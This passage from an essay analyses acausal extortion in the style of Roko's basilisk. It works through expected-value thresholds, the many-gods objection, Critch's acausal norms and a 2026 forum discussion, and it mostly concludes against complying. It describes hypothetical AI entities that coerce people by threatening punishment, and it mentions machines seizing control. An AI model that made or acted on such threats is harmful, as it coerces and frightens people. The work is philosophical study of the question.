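In the second row, a follower of CDT complies because refusing would cause the punishment. A follower of FDT also complies if nothing else depends on her choice, because this entity, like the researcher who ignores predictions, doesn't respond to her policy.

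One participant described an entity like the one in the third row, which harms everyone except perhaps a few people it likes, and asked what would stop an entity from punishing the people who had helped it. The questioner answered that an entity that did so would have had no reason to bargain with them, since the threat was meant to give them an incentive to help. This is a good reason to expect an incentive-driven entity to spare people who comply, at least if they can predict whether it will. This reasoning has little bearing on a committed entity, which may not be bargaining at all.

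Suppose the target is 99% sure that the entity would be incentive-driven, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it would be committed to punishing refusers. She loses 50 on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so she should comply. Refusing is better only if the chance of a committed entity is below one in 500. So even if an incentive-driven entity would leave her alone, that doesn't settle whether she should refuse. An entity that starts with CDT has no reason to become committed, and a builder who wanted to frighten people would have to publicise his plan. Both are reasons to think a committed entity unlikely, but they don't show that its chance is below one in 500.

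With the values used here, complying and refusing are equally good if complying lowers the overall chance of punishment by one in 1,000. The questioner estimated a larger reduction than that, while the other participant's estimate of about one in 10 billion was ten million times smaller than the threshold. But if the harm were a billion times as bad as complying, a reduction of one in a billion would be enough. The questioner's "might have to give in" makes sense for someone who thinks the harm is that large.

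### Reasons to refuse that need no influence

The calculation assumes that the target knows what complying involves, but nobody has told her. In Roko's version, the entity punished anyone who gave less than their whole disposable income, so a small contribution would have earned no protection. If the entity is 1% likely to be committed, and her small act has only a one in ten chance of counting as compliance, the act lowers her chance of punishment by 0.001 if the entity exists. This is half the break-even difference of 0.002. If she instead does everything she can think of, and this costs her 1,000 rather than 10, the break-even difference rises to 0.2.

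Unlike an ordinary blackmail victim, who knows when he has paid, someone who infers a demand by reasoning can always wonder whether she has done enough. This uncertainty is a drawback of trying to comply. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong moderator's FAQ, reports that about once a month a new user arrives on the forum frightened by such threats. Explanations rarely satisfy them, because they then worry that they have missed an exception. The moderator thinks that people in this state usually do better to turn to something else, sleep, exercise, and talk to friends or a therapist than to look for a complete refutation, and this advice doesn't depend on any theory of acausal influence.

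The target may also have a moral reason to refuse: she may not want to work for something that punishes people, even if her work makes no difference. In the same way, a person may refuse to sign a petition for a cruel law that is certain to pass, because she doesn't want to take part in it. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will give this reason no weight when *d* is exactly zero. One participant in the discussion argued that those who threaten harm are to blame for it, and that their victims have no obligation to help them. The questioner replied that blaming them doesn't stop them from causing the harm. Both points are true, since the first is about what the target owes and the second is about what may happen to her.

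If the target might have a little influence, the consequences for other people matter too. Suppose that complying would give her a one in ten million chance of bringing about an entity that punishes a million people. The expected number of people punished because of her is then 0.1, which is a harm of 1,000 at the values used here. With a 1% chance that the entity is committed, complying benefits her by 40 on average. If she cares about other people's suffering even a twentieth as much as her own, she should refuse. She can't consistently dismiss the risk to others as too small if she acts on tiny risks to herself.

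### Entities that make opposite demands

The decision depends on the difference between *r* and *s*. Even a high chance that the entity punishes refusers is no reason to comply if it is equally likely to punish people who comply. A long dispute about Pascal's wager, which the respondent used as a comparison, centres on the same difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists the "many-gods objection" among the classic challenges to the wager. Denis Diderot made this objection when he remarked that an imam could reason the same way.

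A defender of the wager can answer that people should still choose some god and hope it is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two replies. Infinite rewards might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives supreme pleasure whatever people believe. Or a god might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. Such a god corresponds to the last row of the table, and because one is possible, the target can't conclude that she should help at least one of the many entities demanding help.

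The mere possibility of an opposite demand is not enough, though. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Duncan describes an urn containing a million balls, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if the ball drawn is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinitely good, both tickets have infinite expected value, but anyone would choose the first. Probabilities must therefore still matter when the prize is enormous, so Duncan treats salvation as an arbitrarily large finite good.

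He then compares a god who saves only Christians with a god who saves only sceptics. Believing is better than not believing only if the first god's probability exceeds the second's by more than the worldly loss from believing divided by the value of salvation. This condition has the same form as the target's. Salvation is worth so much that the fraction is almost zero, so the choice depends on which god is more probable.

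Duncan admits that a god who favours sceptics sounds very unlikely. He still argues that a responsible person shouldn't judge the Christian god any more probable, because those who are uncertain whether God exists are equally uncertain about what God would require. He bases this partly on the weakness of the New Testament as evidence, since its narratives contain inconsistencies and were written down decades after the events. Believers will dispute this, but they at least have testimony to argue about, while the target, without any testimony, knows the entity's demand only from her own reasoning.

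Several participants in the 2026 discussion went further, claiming that the demands cancel out. One wrote that people are "being acausally-mugged in every direction", so they can't obey everyone or work out which threats are more credible. Another imagined two similar stories about a powerful being, one giving a reason to act and the other a reason to do the opposite. A third proposed that there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible minds on each side, which would make any one of them negligible to any other.

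The questioner objected that the possibilities aren't equally likely, because an entity that people on Earth might build has more to do with the target than an arbitrary mind does. The questioner also thought that being unable to consider every case didn't rule out an approximation, since physicists get useful answers from sums over infinitely many particle paths. But physicists can check their approximations against experiments, which the target can't do.

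Simply counting possible minds is a poor argument, because nothing justifies giving them all the same weight. Two sets of unknown probabilities are also unlikely to balance exactly, but the target arguably can't trust her estimate of which is larger when the difference may be only a few parts in a thousand, or far less. One participant warned that anxiety can make an imagined scenario feel more plausible than it is. A person who has spent months thinking about an entity that punishes refusal, and a few minutes thinking about its opposite, will probably find the first easier to believe in.

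### Whether expecting an entity breaks the tie

The questioner thought that expecting people to build the entity broke the symmetry between opposite demands. The respondent accepted that the comparison with Pascal's wager no longer applied to someone with this expectation.

Expecting an entity to exist raises *p*, which makes complying easier to justify. If the chance of creation is one in 1,000, complying can't be worthwhile at the values used here, even against an entity that is certain to punish refusers and spare everyone else. If the chance is 50%, a difference of 0.002 between *r* and *s* is enough, and if creation is certain, 0.001 is enough. The target then has more reason to care what the entity would do, but she learns nothing about whom it would punish from knowing that it will exist.

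An entity that wants to exist seems more likely to punish people who refuse to help create it than people who help. This is a reasonable argument about someone who could affect its creation, but the entity gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot. The same is true of a rival that wants to prevent the first entity from existing. If both know that a person has no influence, she can disregard them, and the entities that remain dangerous to her are mostly those that punish for some other reason.

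Still, *r* may be somewhat larger than *s*. A human builder who put a rule about punishment into his creation would more probably aim it at people who hadn't helped than at people who had, and an entity might overestimate what she could do. But there might also be minds that punish people for giving in to blackmail. We can only guess whether the difference exceeds one in 500.

One participant suggested that minds that regret existing might be rare but have much stronger preferences. Stronger preferences matter to the target only if they make punishment more likely or more severe. If such minds were a tenth as common as those that punish refusal but would inflict ten times the harm on people who complied, the two threats would cancel out. But minds that only wanted to discourage their own creation would also have no reason to threaten someone who couldn't affect it.

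The questioner also argued that the best-known version of the threat was a natural point for people and entities to converge on, because so many people had thought about it. Another participant replied that what seems prominent to people now has very little effect on which minds come to exist. The questioner accepted this, but thought that it could still affect how those minds choose to behave. That is possible, since an entity deciding whether to threaten people would want to know what they expected. But the best-known response to Roko's argument was to reject it, so an entity that studied the record would find that few people had obeyed the threat.

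### Norms among distant minds

Other participants hoped that powerful minds would have reasons to suppress blackmail. The best-developed account comes from Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about acausal trade. He thinks stories about two distant minds simulating each other and striking a bargain are misleading. Simulations take a lot of computation, and a mind would do better to work out what many others would accept than to trade with each one separately. It would then discover or help create general norms, by a process he compares to moral philosophy. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of the norms to resemble ordinary human ones.

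He bases part of this on Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Suppose several agents are designed to keep a norm if they can prove the statement "If there is a proof that we all keep the norm, then we all keep it." If there were a proof that they all kept the norm, the statement would be easy to prove, since its conclusion would already be proved. By their design, they would then keep the norm. This reasoning is itself a proof of the statement, so they do keep the norm. None of them has to simulate the others or reason endlessly about what each thinks the others think.

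The proof would work equally well for a norm of leaving humans alone and a norm of punishing those who refuse to help. Critch therefore needs a separate argument that the norms would be humane, and he bases it on boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Minds that have never met could all notice such boundaries and settle on a rule against crossing them without consent. In one of his examples, someone who lets another mind influence her beliefs should receive true and helpful beliefs. An acausal threat would break that rule, because it uses the target's own reasoning about the entity to frighten her.

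Critch presents this attractive idea only as a starting point. He points out that norms are not laws of physics, and that people often treat one another badly despite them. He strongly suspects that artificial minds would not automatically discover and obey the norms he describes. A commenter asked why civilisations should settle on norms instead of merging their aims into one. The commenter also worried that many civilisations may have lost control to machines they built by accident, in which case those machines might make up most of the society that sets the norms.

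One participant in the 2026 discussion claimed to have committed to joining an alliance against minds that set out to bring about what others most dislike, and against anyone who helps them. Such an alliance would lower *r* if it stopped blackmailers, and would raise *s* if it punished people who gave in. The participant expected the strongest networks of cooperators to be more powerful than any network of blackmailers, because cooperators can all agree on one simple rule while blackmailers want many different things.

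Blackmail can happen even though carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that policies which are best in advance can still end in conflict. Two drivers may each sensibly decide never to reverse on a narrow bridge, because most people give way to a driver who won't. If these two meet, neither can cross.

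Soares also doubts that other minds would protect humans out of principle. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he considers whether a machine that exploits people too simple to see through it would lose more than it gained because minds elsewhere refused to trade with it. He thinks not, because minds that follow theories like FDT cooperate only to get more of what they want. The same reasoning gives the target some comfort, since such a mind would use resources to punish her only if it gained something by doing so.

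Even a strong norm against blackmail would do the least to protect the target from a committed entity, which is the kind she most needs protection from, because the prospect of a penalty would not change what that entity does. If other minds would penalise blackmail, an incentive-driven entity has another reason to avoid it, but such an entity already had no reason to threaten her. To protect her from a committed entity, cooperators would have to prevent anyone from creating it or be close enough to stop it by force. A distant mind that influences others only through their reasoning can do neither, unless the entity or its builder is still deciding whether to make the commitment.

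The questioner's main objection was that the norms might not cover humans. Powerful minds might agree not to harm one another and still care as little about humans as humans care about the microbes they kill with soap. Another participant answered that minds with roughly human values could be the largest single group, since minds whose makers failed to give them such values would want many different things. The questioner replied that minds with no particular concern for people would still outnumber that group. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* finds Critch's view useful but agrees that humans probably can't take part in such a society yet. It compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

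The objection is a good reason not to rely on the norms for protection, but a weaker reason to expect blackmail. People don't threaten microbes, because microbes can't understand a threat or change their behaviour in response to one. If the gap between the entity and its target were that wide, her reasoning about its plans would be too crude for a threat to be worth making. The entity might still harm her through indifference, as people harm microbes when they wash their hands, but that kind of harm would fall equally on people who complied and people who refused.
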